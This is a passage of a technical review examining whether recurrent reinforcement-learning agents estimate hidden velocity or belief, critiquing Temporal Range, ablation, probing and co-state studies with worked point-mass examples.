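| 1 | 7.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 7.9 |
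| 5 | 13.9 | 15.1 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 18.4 | 16.6 | 12.2 |

The measured values tend to rise with $k$, but those for the LEM network are much closer to the formula than to $k$. The GRU copies almost perfectly at $k = 1$ but still scores 8.4. Exact agreement with the formula is unlikely because a real network's sensitivities change from step to step.

The researchers also tried replacing the average in $w_t$ with a maximum. The scores then clustered around 16 for most tasks, which they attribute to the largest sensitivities being similar across tasks. A simpler explanation is that, under the formula with a maximum, any agent that depends equally strongly on the previous observation at every step scores exactly 16. On Copy-1, the four networks scored between 15.5 and 16.0.

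### What the CartPole results show

A good agent needs no memory on CartPole, because it sees all positions and velocities. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report in their abstract that Temporal Range stays small in such tasks, and in the text they put it at about 1 for the GRU and about 3 for LEM. But their table lists 1.9 for the GRU, 9.9 for LEM, 9.6 for the LSTM and 12.4 for a state-space model called LinOSS. Elsewhere they interpret the higher values as a sign that these networks rely on more history than they need. This may be true, but the values don't establish it, because an agent that used only the previous observation could score nearly 8.

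All four networks achieved between 91 and 100 per cent of the maximum return on CartPole, yet their scores were very different. The LEM network's score would have been a poor guide to the GRU's, which weakens the paper's suggestion to train and measure a LEM network on the same task when the original agent's gradients are unavailable.

Window ablation is a more direct test. At every step, the researchers erased the hidden state and rebuilt it from the last $m$ observations, with $m$ ranging from 1 to 64. On CartPole, the GRU and the LSTM achieved their best returns with a single observation, even though the LSTM's Temporal Range was 9.6. On a harder version called Stateless CartPole, the best window was 8 observations for the GRU (Temporal Range 4.4) and LEM (12.5), and 16 for the LSTM (13.7) and LinOSS (12.5). LEM's best window was therefore shorter than its Temporal Range.

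Another experiment gave larger LEM networks windows of observations, with the length set by the Temporal Range of smaller LEM networks. On a noisy version of Stateless CartPole, a window of 14 observations gave a score of 0.95, and a window half as long gave 0.64. At the end of training, when the network kept its hidden state throughout the episode, it scored 0.47. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues conclude that the window preserves performance, but the score with 14 observations was twice the score at the end of training. This suggests that something else also changed between training and evaluation, or that the continuous hidden state was hurting the network's performance.

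Another difficulty with ablations is that poor performance can come partly from the value that replaces the missing input. The example policy produces the same forces when it has only the last two readings. When it has only the current reading, something must replace the previous position. If erasing the memory sets that position to zero, the policy becomes $u = -15p$, and the oscillation grows by 3.7 per cent a step. If the current reading replaces it, the policy becomes $u = -p$, and the oscillation grows much more slowly.

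It is also unclear which variables Stateless CartPole hides. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues write that it hides positions, as do Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023) in *POPGym*, the paper that introduced the task's benchmark library. However, the example code in the library's documentation suggests that the task hides velocities. In POPGym's *Environment Quickstart*, the code creates "a stateless cartpole environment" from a class named PositionOnlyCartPoleEasy and prints the observation 0.035 and 0.022. These values are the first and third entries of the full state, which are the cart's position and the pole's angle according to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*. The text of the *Quickstart* nevertheless calls them velocities.

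The printed numbers are better evidence than the descriptions, so the networks probably saw positions and had to work out velocities. The short windows are consistent with this, because estimating velocity takes only a few recent positions, but they don't prove it. An agent that saw only velocities could still infer the pole's angle from how quickly its rotation sped up.

For questions about control, it also matters whether one measures the agent's actions or its predictions of reward. In *POPGym Arcade*, Wang and colleagues computed a related quantity, recall density, from the sensitivities at the last step only, which avoids the averaging problem. They found that value predictions depended on observations from throughout the episode, even in games where the current screen contained everything the agent needed. But an old observation that raises the predicted value of every action by the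 same amount doesn't change which action the agent chooses.

### Recovering velocity from the actions alone

An outsider who knows the agent's policy can sometimes work out the velocity without seeing any positions. For the example policy without noise, three successive forces are enough:

$$\frac{p_t - p_{t-1}}{0.1} = 10\,\big[\,u_t - u_{t+1} - 0.075\,(u_t + u_{t-1})\,\big].$$

This works because the outsider also knows how forces move the mass, but it is very sensitive to randomness in the agent's actions. Action noise of 0.35 N makes the velocity estimate wrong by about 5 m/s, so in practice the outsider needs a filter that combines many actions.

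Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026), in *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, built such a filter for a simulated aircraft that has to stay near a target. The agent sees its position and velocity relative to the target, has no memory, and chooses a bank angle every half second. The filter, a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear systems, compares each chosen bank angle with the one the policy would choose in the estimated state, and uses the difference to correct the estimate.

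An agent trained only to stay near the target was hard to track. It tended to circle the target at a constant bank angle, giving the same command at every point on the circle. In about 32 per cent of 14,500 episodes, the position estimate drifted out of a region 1 km across. After 200 s, the average velocity error over all episodes was 14.2 m/s, nearly as large as the aircraft's speed of 16 m/s. Excluding the episodes in which the estimate drifted out of the region, it was 4.3 m/s.

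Enriquez Fernandez and Bird then trained another agent with an extra reward for keeping the filter's estimate accurate. The average velocity error fell to 2.9 m/s, and the agent lost only about 1 per cent of its reward for staying near the target. It still flew in a roughly circular path, but the centre was slightly off the target, so the commands varied along the way. The commands revealed the full state over about 50 s, or two circuits, but not at any single moment.

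Success at this task doesn't show that the agent uses velocity. Under the memoryless policy $u = -p$, each force reveals the current position, so an outsider can calculate the velocity from two successive forces even though the agent has no estimate of it. Failure doesn't show that the agent ignores velocity, because an agent that sees its velocity and uses it to hold a steady circle can be impossible to locate.

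### Equal behaviour from different memories

Three different agents can all follow the example policy. The first stores the previous position and computes $-15p_t + 14p_{t-1}$ directly. The second also stores the previous position, but after each reading it calculates the average velocity $v$ over the last step, stores $v$ as a separate number, and applies $-p_t - 1.4v$. The third also runs a Kalman filter, whose accurate velocity estimate never reaches the readout. All three produce the same force for every possible sequence of readings, including shifted ones, so regression, the shift test and Memory Lens give the same results for each. Temporal Range does too, because it depends only on how outputs change with inputs.

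Behaviour can still rule out some possibilities. An agent that corrects its velocity for the last force has the extra weight of −0.07 on that force, and a slow observer has a long tail of weights on old positions. With enough data, these methods can determine the formula relating an agent's readings to its forces, including how strongly it reacts to velocity. They can't determine whether the network calculates a velocity along the way, which requires examining its hidden state.

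## What has been found in the hidden states of trained agents?

Researchers have examined the hidden states of many trained networks, but few of those networks had to infer a velocity. More often they had to infer a location, the layout of a maze or the goal of the current task. The two cases closest to inferring velocity are a network that balances a pendulum using its angle and one that steers a point mass using its position.

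### A ring for the pendulum's angle

Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024), in *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers*, trained plain recurrent networks of 64 units to hold a pendulum upright. Some agents received only the angle, and others also received the angular velocity. Training lasted 100 updates of 1,024 simulated steps each, or about 500 episodes.

The researchers mapped each agent's torque over angle and angular velocity. The boundary between positive and negative torques sharpened during training in both kinds of agent. It became sharper in the agents that received the velocity, which also applied almost no torque at high speeds. An angle-only agent can vary its torque with velocity at a fixed angle only by using its memory, so these maps are evidence that the memory carries information about motion. But they describe behaviour, so they don't show how the memory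 stores that information.

Huang and colleagues then plotted the hidden states of the angle-only agents along their first two principal components, the directions in which the states vary most. Over training, the states settled onto a ring, and a state's position on the ring corresponded to the pendulum's angle. A network without memory could form such a ring, because the agent observes the angle and $h_t$ already includes the current observation.

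A plot of the largest components, like this one, could easily omit information about velocity, even when that information matters most for control. Suppose a point-mass agent's hidden state consists of the current and previous positions, and that in the record positions vary by about 0.5 m and velocities by about 0.5 m/s. The two positions are nearly equal, so almost all of the variation lies along their sum. Their difference, which carries the velocity, accounts for only 0.25% of the variance. Yet in the policy $u_t = -15p_t + 14p_{t-1}$, velocity affects the force more than position does, changing it by about 0.7 N compared with about 0.5 N.

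The pendulum networks also developed two fixed points, which are hidden states that stay the same from step to step if the input does. A stable one, associated with the upright pendulum, appeared first and gradually moved towards the hidden state for the goal angle. Across five training runs, the agent earned more reward the closer this point was to that state. An unstable fixed point for the hanging pendulum appeared later. Their stability is the reverse of the physical pendulum's, which is unstable when upright and stable when hanging. Both points correspond to a pendulum at rest, so they don't show how the network represents movement.

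The study's measure of memory length is more relevant to velocity. Near a given hidden state, one can approximate the network by a linear system, which keeps a fraction $r$ of its content per step along each of its characteristic directions. The corresponding integration time is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\ln r|}$$

steps. The point-mass observer with $L = 2$ keeps 0.8 of its content per step, for example, which gives 4.5 steps. In the pendulum agents the five longest integration times rose early in training and then fell, a pattern that Huang and colleagues call "explore then compress". The fall makes sense if the agents needed only velocity from the past, since a few exact readings of the angle are enough to estimate it. But an integration time measures how long the network can hold something, whatever that is, and the study has no probe for velocity.

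### The point mass in a trained network

Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, trained networks of 100 units on nearly the same point mass as in the running example. Each network observes the position and is trained to minimize the squared distance of both position and velocity from zero. A time step lasts one unit instead of 0.1 s, and each 50-step episode starts from a random position and velocity.

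The networks learned in three stages. They first learned to push against the displacement, roughly $u = -kp$, which reduced the cost quickly. The oscillation grew, as it does under every rule of this kind. The cost then stayed almost level for a long time, until the networks learned to damp the oscillation. In the last stage, they learned to bring the mass to the target quickly and without oscillating.

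To follow this process, Ger and Barak recorded the true position and velocity during training and fitted the network's output with

$$u_t \approx -k_1\,p_t - k_2\,v_t.$$

With Ger and Barak's time step, the motion dies away only if the velocity gain $k_2$ exceeds the position gain $k_1$ and neither is too large. The plateau ended as the fitted gains crossed into this stable region. Ger and Barak conclude that the network had to infer velocity to reach it, and describe this stage as "building a world model". The fitted gains show that the force had come to depend on velocity, but they don't show what the network stored, and the main analyses don't probe the hidden state.

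The mathematical model in the same paper suggests an answer. Ger and Barak simplify the network to a linear one in which a single number $c$ carries everything from one step to the next. Written out, it works as follows:

$$c_t = a\,c_{t-1} + b\,p_t, \qquad u_t = -k\,p_t + d\,c_{t-1}.$$

If $a$ is zero, $c$ is the last position multiplied by a constant. If $a$ lies between 0 and 1, $c$ is a fading sum of past positions, like a memory trace. Like the observer's number $z$, it then mixes position and velocity rather than storing them separately. The simplified network therefore damps the motion by comparing the current position with older ones. After training, a single component also dominated the recurrent weights of the full nonlinear networks, so their memory may well work similarly.

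From the same starting weights, training on short episodes initially pushed a network further from stability, while training on long ones pushed it closer. A slowly growing oscillation has little effect on performance if the episode ends early, so in short episodes a stronger pull towards the target helps more than damping. Ger and Barak computed gradients directly, but most reinforcement learning must rely on noisier estimates, which could change how these stages unfold.

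### How much the hidden state tells about the belief

The other approach is to quantify how much information the hidden state contains about the belief. Lambrechts and colleagues measured this mutual information, in bits, for recurrent networks they trained to predict the value of each action.

Mutual information is hard to compute for vectors with many entries, so they trained a second network to estimate it. This network received a hidden state together with a belief and gave the pair a score $T$. In some pairs the two came from the same history, and in others they were matched at random. The estimate is

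$$I \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}\big[e^{T}\big],$$

and training adjusts the scores to make the right-hand side as large as possible. If hidden states and beliefs were unrelated, no scoring rule could raise it above zero.

In one group of tasks, the agent saw at the start which side the treasure was on, then walked down a corridor to a T-junction. In the other, it walked over a mountain and observed only a noisy reading of its altitude. Lambrechts and colleagues computed the belief exactly for the mazes and approximated it with a set of sampled states for the mountain. They compared five kinds of recurrent network, with four training runs each. In every task, information about the belief and the agent's return both rose during training. The table gives the correlations between the two.

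| Task | Hidden variables | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, corridor of 50 | Position, treasure's side | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Maze, corridor of 100 | Position, treasure's side | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Maze, corridor of 50, 30% random moves | Position, treasure's side | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain | Position | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain, unknown heading | Position, heading | 0.60 | 0.62 |

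These correlations combine measurements from different stages of training. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects the other, so the correlations are weaker evidence than they appear to be that a better belief causes a better return. The comparison between types of network is more persuasive. In the mazes, the LSTM struggled to reach a high return, and its hidden state carried clearly less information about the belief than those of the other networks.

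In the maze with a corridor of 50, no network with less than 5 bits of information about the belief reached the maximum return, and the best networks had about 6.5 bits out of a possible 6.67. Yet to choose its actions, the agent has to remember only which side the treasure is on, which is one bit. The rest is information about how far along the corridor the agent is. The training method can explain why the networks kept it, because they had to predict the discounted value of each action, and a treasure 40 steps away is worth less than one 10 steps away. Lambrechts and colleagues note that predicting values generally takes a richer memory than acting well. A network trained only to choose actions might therefore keep much less of the belief.

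The agents also kept some information they didn't need. Information about the irrelevant drifting variables fell during training, but in the maze with four such variables, the GRU's hidden state still held more information about them than about the relevant variables, because there was much more to know about the irrelevant ones. Irrelevant information kept falling and relevant information kept rising long after the agent had reached the best policy, so an agent's memory can keep changing after its score has stopped changing.

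None of these tasks has a hidden velocity, since the agent moves one step at a time. Mutual information also stays the same under any reversible recoding, so it couldn't distinguish a stored velocity from a stored previous position.

Two further studies support the view that recurrent networks learn to encode beliefs. In *Echo of Bayes* (2025), probes of trained recurrent networks reconstructed belief distributions that closely matched the true ones in two environments. The paper also hypothesizes that the learned memory functions perform approximate Bayesian inference, which is a stronger claim than that beliefs can be recovered from the networks. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* found belief information in a network trained only to estimate value, provided the network had enough capacity.

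### Memory that contains a belief and something else

A hidden state can contain the whole belief without being equivalent to it. Suppose a point-mass agent observes $p = 1$ and remembers its previous position and last force. A previous position of 1.1 with no force implies a velocity of −1 m/s, and so does a previous position of 1.11 with a force of +2 N. One can calculate the velocity from the memory but not the reverse, because the agent stores these two histories differently, even though they require the same action.

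Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, tested whether hidden states and beliefs are equivalent in the stricter sense that each can be translated into the other. They trained one model to translate hidden states into beliefs and another to do the reverse. They then measured how far the translated states were from the real ones, and how much return the agent would lose by acting on them.

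One study compared agents trained on reward alone with agents that also learned to predict the next observation and reward. In a game with two slot machines of unknown payout rates, both kinds played almost optimally, but the memory of the agents that learned to predict was closer to the optimal belief. This held across a range of tasks. In a harder game, where the agent had to pay for a hint about which machine was best, only the agents that learned to predict found a good policy.

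Kuo and colleagues show that an agent can act almost perfectly without holding a compact belief. In their tasks, the hidden variables were payout rates, which of two doors hid a tiger, and a cart's goal. The agent chose the cart's velocity as its action, so it did not need to estimate that velocity.

### Probes in a navigating drone

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studies a more practical task, in which a simulated drone crosses a 20 by 20 m area among up to ten other aircraft by choosing how fast to turn. Its readings of the three nearest aircraft are noisy and often out of date, and it sees its destination for only 5 of every 45 steps. A policy without memory never got beyond the easiest level, which had three other aircraft, and succeeded there about 10 per cent of the time. An agent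 with a 64-unit LSTM reached the level with all ten.

The researchers fitted linear probes to the LSTM's hidden states from 250 simulated flights and tested the probes on 250 others. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score of 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

| Variable | Score |
|---|---|
| Agent's next action | 0.91 |
| Agent's own position | 0.80–0.86 |
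| Distance to the nearest aircraft | 0.72 |
| Position and distance 1 s earlier | 0.72–0.84 |
| Position and distance 3 s earlier | 0.55–0.64 |
| Distance 1 s later | 0.70 |
| Distance 3 s later | 0.69 |

Conrad and colleagues interpret the hidden state as a summary of the past and present that also contains short-range predictions. Several of the scores can be explained without assuming that much. The drone's observation includes its distance to the edges of the area, so determining its current position takes little or no memory. The drone flies at a constant 1.5 m/s, so its current position is a good estimate of where it was one second earlier, off by at most 1.5 m. Likewise, the current distance to another aircraft is a fair estimate of the distance a second later.

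The drone observes only the distance and direction of the other aircraft, so it has to cope with their hidden velocities. Its own speed never changes, so it doesn't have to estimate that. A future distance depends partly on how fast the two aircraft are approaching each other, but these scores don't separate the effect of that speed from the effect of the present distance.

The study also linked the decodable information to how the flight goes. An outside controller sometimes took over the steering for one or two seconds, after which the probes predicted less accurately. Conrad and colleagues measured how often an interrupted flight failed when the same flight had succeeded without an interruption. This happened in 39 per cent of cases in the quarter of flights where the probes lost the least accuracy, and in 54 per cent in the quarter where they lost the most. The link remained after the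 researchers accounted for how far the drone had been pushed off its path. They do not attribute the link to any single variable in the hidden state.

### Hidden states that run in loops

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how the hidden state moves rather than which variables it encodes. Its agents used plain recurrent networks, GRUs or Mamba, a state-space model, to solve mazes and play video games. Each agent attempted the same maze or level many times and kept its memory between attempts. Once its behaviour had settled, its hidden state repeatedly followed the same closed loop.

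To test whether the loops were stable, the researchers ran pairs of simulations that differed by a tiny disturbance and averaged the logarithm of the factor by which the difference grew at each step. The average was below zero for trained networks, so disturbances died out, and above zero for networks with random weights. They attribute the loops to the repeated resets. An agent that returns to the same starting point and repeats the same actions receives the same sequence of observations, and a memory in which the influence of past inputs fades will settle into a matching cycle.

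By this explanation, if the point mass repeated the same path, the hidden state would run in a loop whether it held a previous position, a velocity estimate or a memory trace. All three kinds of memory are also stable. The observer with $L = 2$ shrinks an error to 0.8 of its size at each step, so the average logarithm of the shrinkage factor is −0.22, and a stored position is replaced after one step. Li and colleagues also found that agents that behaved more alike had more similar loops. The hidden information in their tasks was which maze or level the agent was in, and they did not look for velocity.

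### A state estimate or a co-state?

Most of this work is based on the assumption that memory naturally holds an estimate of the state. Leeftink and colleagues propose that it instead holds the co-state, which is the sensitivity of future cost to the state.

The idea comes from Pontryagin's minimum principle, a set of conditions that every optimal course of action must satisfy. Take the continuous point mass with the cost $\tfrac12(p^2 + u^2)$ added up over time. This is half the cost used before, which makes the formulas simpler and leaves the best force unchanged. The co-state has one entry for position and one for velocity:

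$$\lambda_p = \sqrt2\,p + v, \qquad \lambda_v = p + \sqrt2\,v.$$

According to the principle, the best force at each moment minimises the immediate cost plus the cost of where the motion is leading,

$$\tfrac12(p^2 + u^2) + \lambda_p\,v + \lambda_v\,u.$$

The minimum is at $u = -\lambda_v$, which equals $-p - \sqrt2\,v$. For the alias pair at $p = 1$, the co-state is (0.41, −0.41) when the mass approaches the target at 1 m/s and (2.41, 2.41) when it moves away at the same speed. An agent that stored $\lambda_v$ could compute its force by flipping the sign.

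When the velocity is hidden, the agent has to use its estimates in place of the true values. For a linear system with a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, Leeftink and colleagues show that an optimal agent can keep the hidden state

$$h = P\hat x,$$

where $\hat x$ is the Kalman filter's estimate of the state and $P$ is a fixed matrix that depends on the equations of motion and the cost. For the point mass,

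$$P = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt2 & 1 \\ 1 & \sqrt2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is invertible, so each quantity determines the other. For instance, the velocity estimate is $\sqrt2\,\lambda_v - \lambda_p$. A linear probe that decodes velocity from such a hidden state would decode the co-state equally well, so this kind of measurement cannot favour one account over the other.

When $P$ is not invertible, the co-state does not determine the state. For example, if the agent only has to stop the mass, and it doesn't matter where, position has no effect on the future cost. The co-state then contains only velocity, so one can't recover the position from it. In nonlinear systems, the co-state is a curved function of the state, so a fixed matrix no longer relates the two.

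An agent that tracks the co-state still has to estimate something. Pontryagin's principle includes equations for how the co-state changes, and for the point mass they are

$$\dot\lambda_p = -p, \qquad \dot\lambda_v = -\lambda_p.$$

The co-state equations seem well suited to an agent that sees only positions, since velocity doesn't appear in them, but the agent has to correct its co-state by comparing its predictions with what it observes. Without correction, a small initial error in the co-state doubles about every second. In the solution of Leeftink and colleagues, the Kalman filter makes this correction, expressed in the units of the co-state. They describe the belief and co-state accounts as "nested rather than opposed", since the belief contains all the information that the agent could use and the co-state is the part that the best action requires.

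The theory also suggests that networks whose memory updates are linear in the memory could hold a co-state most naturally, because the equations for the co-state are linear in the co-state, even if the environment is nonlinear. State-space models have such updates, as do simplified versions of the GRU and LSTM whose gates depend only on the observation. The ordinary GRU and LSTM do not, because their gates also depend on the hidden state.

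### The test on a model nerve cell

To find out which quantity trained networks hold, Leeftink and colleagues used the FitzHugh–Nagumo system, a simple model of a nerve cell:

$$\dot v = v - \tfrac{1}{3}v^3 - w + u, \qquad \dot w = v.$$

Here $v$ is a voltage, $w$ is a slower recovery variable and $u$ is the agent's input. Without input, the system oscillates. The agent has to bring it to rest while observing only $v$, so $w$ is hidden. Since $v$ is the rate at which $w$ changes, the agent observes the equivalent of a velocity and has to infer the equivalent of a position, which is the reverse of the point-mass problem.

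The researchers computed 500 optimal trajectories and their co-states. They then trained ten agents for each of six network types, all with 64 hidden units, on the same cost function. They fitted a linear regression from the hidden state to the optimal co-state and measured its accuracy by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the co-state that the regression explains.

The researchers compared each agent with one whose memory tracks the state perfectly and does nothing else. A linear regression from the true state to the co-state gives an $R^2$ of 0.870, which is below 1 because the relationship is nonlinear. They treat this value as a ceiling for memory that only estimates the state, and recalculate it for the states each agent visited. In the table, LRU and S6 are state-space models, and minGRU and minLSTM are the simplified gated networks.

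| Network | State, $R^2$ | Co-state, $R^2$ | Co-state relative to ceiling | Relative to ceiling after co-state training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.810 | 0.727 | −0.140 | +0.066 |
| GRU | 0.929 | 0.870 | +0.003 | +0.088 |
| minGRU | 0.960 | 0.885 | +0.024 | +0.055 |
| minLSTM | 0.953 | 0.864 | +0.003 | +0.060 |
| LRU | 0.947 | 0.865 | +0.008 | +0.033 |
| S6 | 0.959 | 0.909 | +0.049 | +0.060 |

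With reward alone, only S6 clearly exceeded the ceiling. Four types were close to it, and the LSTM was far below. In five of the six types, the regression also recovered the state itself with an $R^2$ of at least 0.93. The simplest interpretation is that most of these networks learned a good estimate of the state and little about the co-state beyond what follows from that estimate. minGRU, minLSTM and LRU stayed near the ceiling even though they have the right kind of update, so having it was not enough to exceed the ceiling.

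S6's higher score isn't conclusive evidence for the co-state either. The ceiling applies to a memory that is a linear copy of the state, so a network that also held a few nonlinear functions of the state, such as $v^3$, could exceed it without organising its memory around future cost. The design also slightly favoured the co-state. The agents had a linear readout, and near the target the best input is proportional to one entry of the co-state, so an agent that acts well there must hold that entry in linear form.

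The last column of the table shows the results when Leeftink and colleagues trained the hidden state towards the co-state directly. The target was the gradient of the critic's predicted future cost with respect to the current observation. After this training, every type except LRU was clearly above the ceiling, and the regression also recovered the state better in those types. This fits the idea that tracking the co-state includes estimating the state.

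The extra training also improved returns on harder tasks. In one, a simulated running robot with its velocities hidden, a GRU agent earned more reward at every strength of co-state training tested. This task is much closer to the velocity problem than the nerve cell task is, but only the return and the training error were measured, so it remains unknown whether the ordinary agent's memory held velocities or co-states.

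### What favours the belief account

The nerve-cell results and those of Lambrechts and colleagues suggest that what reward-trained networks hold is better described as an estimate of the state, but both results need qualifying. Lambrechts and colleagues' networks had to predict values, which encourages them to keep more of the belief than acting requires. The nerve-cell system has only two state variables and both affect the cost, so an agent gains little by leaving anything out.

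Linear memory can also represent beliefs, although Bayes' rule is not linear. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* gives a linear update that reproduces the belief exactly, in logarithmic form, for systems with finitely many states and deterministic transitions. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each state by the likelihood of the new observation, and in logarithms this becomes addition. So good performance by an agent with a state-space model is no reason to think that it tracks the co-state.

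One way to separate the accounts is to change the penalty on force and leave the physics alone. If the penalty on the point mass becomes 16 times as large, the state and its best estimate follow the same equations, but the useful entry of the co-state changes from $p + 1.41v$ to a multiple of $p + 2.83v$. In a network with room for only one or two numbers, a memory built around the co-state should shift its mixture of position and velocity accordingly, whereas a memory built around an estimate could stay the same while the readout changes. Ger and Barak trained point-mass networks with three different penalties on force. All of them went through the same three stages, but the comparison covers their costs, movements, gains and weights, not the mixture of position and velocity in their hidden states.

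## When does reading velocity from a hidden state show that the agent estimates it?

The usual way to look for velocity in a hidden state is to fit a linear probe, a method that *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) applied to image classifiers. The probe's score is hard to interpret because it can be high even when the agent keeps no estimate of velocity.

### The probing procedure

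The researcher runs the trained agent for many episodes and records its hidden state $h_t$ and the true velocity $v_t$ at every step. The simulator supplies the velocity, which the agent never sees. The researcher then sets some episodes aside and fits a ridge regression to the rest. This is a linear formula for velocity, $\hat v_t = w^\top h_t + b$, whose weights minimise

$$\sum_t (v_t - w^\top h_t - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

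The penalty $\lambda$ discourages large weights, which often reflect chance patterns in the data. Finally, the researcher applies the formula to the episodes set aside and reports

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (v_t - \hat v_t)^2}{\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2},$$

where $\bar v$ is the average velocity. A negative value means that the probe does worse than always guessing this average.

The training and test sets have to be split by episode because neighbouring steps are almost identical. If steps from one episode appeared in both sets, a flexible probe could do well by finding the most similar recorded state. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained recurrent agents to steer a hidden state machine towards a goal, and kept each episode entirely in either the training or the test set. To probe a robot policy, *MotionMEM* (2026) divides the episodes into five groups and tests a probe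 on each group after fitting it to the other four. It chooses the probe's regularisation penalty using only the training episodes, and weights all episodes equally so that long ones don't dominate.

A penalty that is too large can hide velocity. In the earlier example, the hidden state is made up of the current and previous positions, and their small difference carries the velocity. With 10,000 steps and entries scaled to equal variance, a penalty of 50 hardly changes the weight on the sum of the two positions, but it halves the weight on their difference, and $R^2$ drops from 1 to 0.75. *MotionMEM* also keeps only the 64 directions in which the hidden state varies most, which could remove velocity in a network that stores it as such a small difference.

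### Carried state or updated state

For the policy $u_t = -15p_t + 14p_{t-1}$, what a probe finds depends on when the researcher records the hidden state. Suppose the readout receives the current position directly, so the agent carries only $p_{t-1}$ from one step to the next. After the agent reads $p_t$, its updated state contains both positions, and a linear probe can estimate velocity by subtracting one from the other. If each episode starts at rest at a random position on either side of the target, this probe has an $R^2$ above 0.99. A researcher who probed only the updated state might conclude that the agent carries velocity between steps, although it carries only the previous position.

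Probing the carried state may not solve the problem. A single old position is compatible with any velocity, yet in these episodes a probe of the carried state predicts velocity with an $R^2$ of 0.67.

### Velocity that follows from position

The carried state predicts velocity so well because a controlled mass keeps to a narrow range of paths. It starts at rest and moves towards the target, so positive positions usually go with negative velocities. The current position alone predicts velocity with an $R^2$ of 0.64, through $v \approx -0.48p$. A hidden state that contained only the latest reading would get the same score.

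The simplest control is to fit the same probe to the current observation and see how much the hidden state adds. A stronger control breaks the link between position and velocity, for example by pushing the mass at random during the episode. If position and velocity are independent and equally spread, the $R^2$ of the formula above falls from 0.64 to −0.23. The formula predicts −0.48 m/s for both states in the alias pair at $p = 1$.

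In such a record the carried state becomes much more informative. The next table compares three agents, assuming that the mass has coasted for the last step and that the observer has converged. A fresh linear probe gives these values of $R^2$ for velocity:

| What the agent carries | Carried state alone | Carried state and current position |
|---|---|---|
| Previous position | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Observer's number, $v - 2p$ | 0.20 | 1.00 |
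| Velocity | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three agents have the information they need, but only the last has velocity in memory before the new reading arrives. The distinction is less clear in a network with many units. If the carried state contains two old positions, a linear probe can recover velocity from it even though no single unit holds velocity.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, used a similar control on world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment responds to actions. They collected test data with a randomly acting policy to cover a wide range of states, and compared each probe's error with that of a probe trained on shuffled targets. For two models that received three successive images of a cart and pole, the velocity error was 10 to 11 per cent of the shuffled probe's error. For versions that received a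 single image, it was about 130 per cent. The single image therefore provided no usable information about velocity, and the lower error with three images must have come from comparing them.

A probe fitted to ordinary episodes can also fail on disturbed ones because the network stores velocity differently there. Conrad and colleagues faced this problem with flights in which an outside controller had interrupted their drone. They fitted a second probe to those flights to tell whether the network had lost information or stored it in another form. Fitting a second probe to disturbed episodes makes sense for the point mass too. Lambrechts and colleagues repeated their measurements on histories with more and more random actions. Information about the belief still rose during training, even on fully random histories, but it was lower when the actions were more random.

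If every episode starts from the same state, velocity depends mainly on how many steps have passed, so a probe can also predict it from a hidden state that only counts steps. To test for this, a researcher can pair each hidden state with the velocity at the same step of a different episode. If the probe still predicts velocity well, it is probably using elapsed time.

### Velocity in an untrained network

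A recurrent network with random weights also keeps traces of its recent inputs. *Reservoir Computing Benchmarks* (Wringe, Trefzer and Stepney, 2024) reviews reservoir computing, which makes use of these traces. In the standard design, an echo state network, the recurrent weights are random and fixed, and only a linear output layer is trained, often by ridge regression. Fitting a linear probe is the same calculation. Fitting one to read velocity from an untrained recurrent network therefore amounts to building a reservoir computer that estimates velocity, and the probe may be accurate.

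Two random units are enough in the point mass. Suppose they happen to act as memory traces with $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.8$. When the mass moves steadily, the first lags behind its position by $0.043v$ and the second by $0.4v$. The probe can recover the velocity exactly as

$$v = 2.8\,(z_{0.3} - z_{0.8}),$$

where $z_{0.3}$ and $z_{0.8}$ are the two traces. No learning has taken place in the network, and no unit holds a velocity.

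The control is to probe untrained networks of the same type and size, fed with the same recorded observations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. Its name comes from a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. The researcher probes $B$ random networks and counts how many score at least as well as the trained one. If there are $k$ of these, the p-value is

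$$\frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. In one of the paper's experiments, probes for whether a film review was positive did far better than chance on every layer of a trained language model, but their results on every layer were statistically indistinguishable from those on the random networks.

A policy network can fail the same test. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed a network that builds molecules step by step. Probes on an untrained copy scored nearly the same for every chemical property they examined, with a difference of less than 0.005 for drug-likeness. They conclude that these properties are easy to decode because of the network's architecture and the way it receives information about atoms.

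The result depends on the choice of random network. A network with very small recurrent weights loses old readings almost immediately, so it is too easy to beat. Several weight scales are therefore worth trying, including the one used at the start of training.

If velocity can be read no more accurately from the trained network than from the random ones, there is no evidence that training put the velocity information there, but the agent may still depend on it. In Wang and colleagues' agents, for example, frozen random units were the only memory that the trained layers could use.

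### A probe that calculates velocity itself

Restricting the probe to linear formulas limits what it can calculate, but on the point mass this hardly helps, because the velocity is just a difference between two positions. It helps more on a pendulum whose angle $\theta$ the agent observes as a sine and a cosine. To find the angular velocity from two such observations, one needs products:

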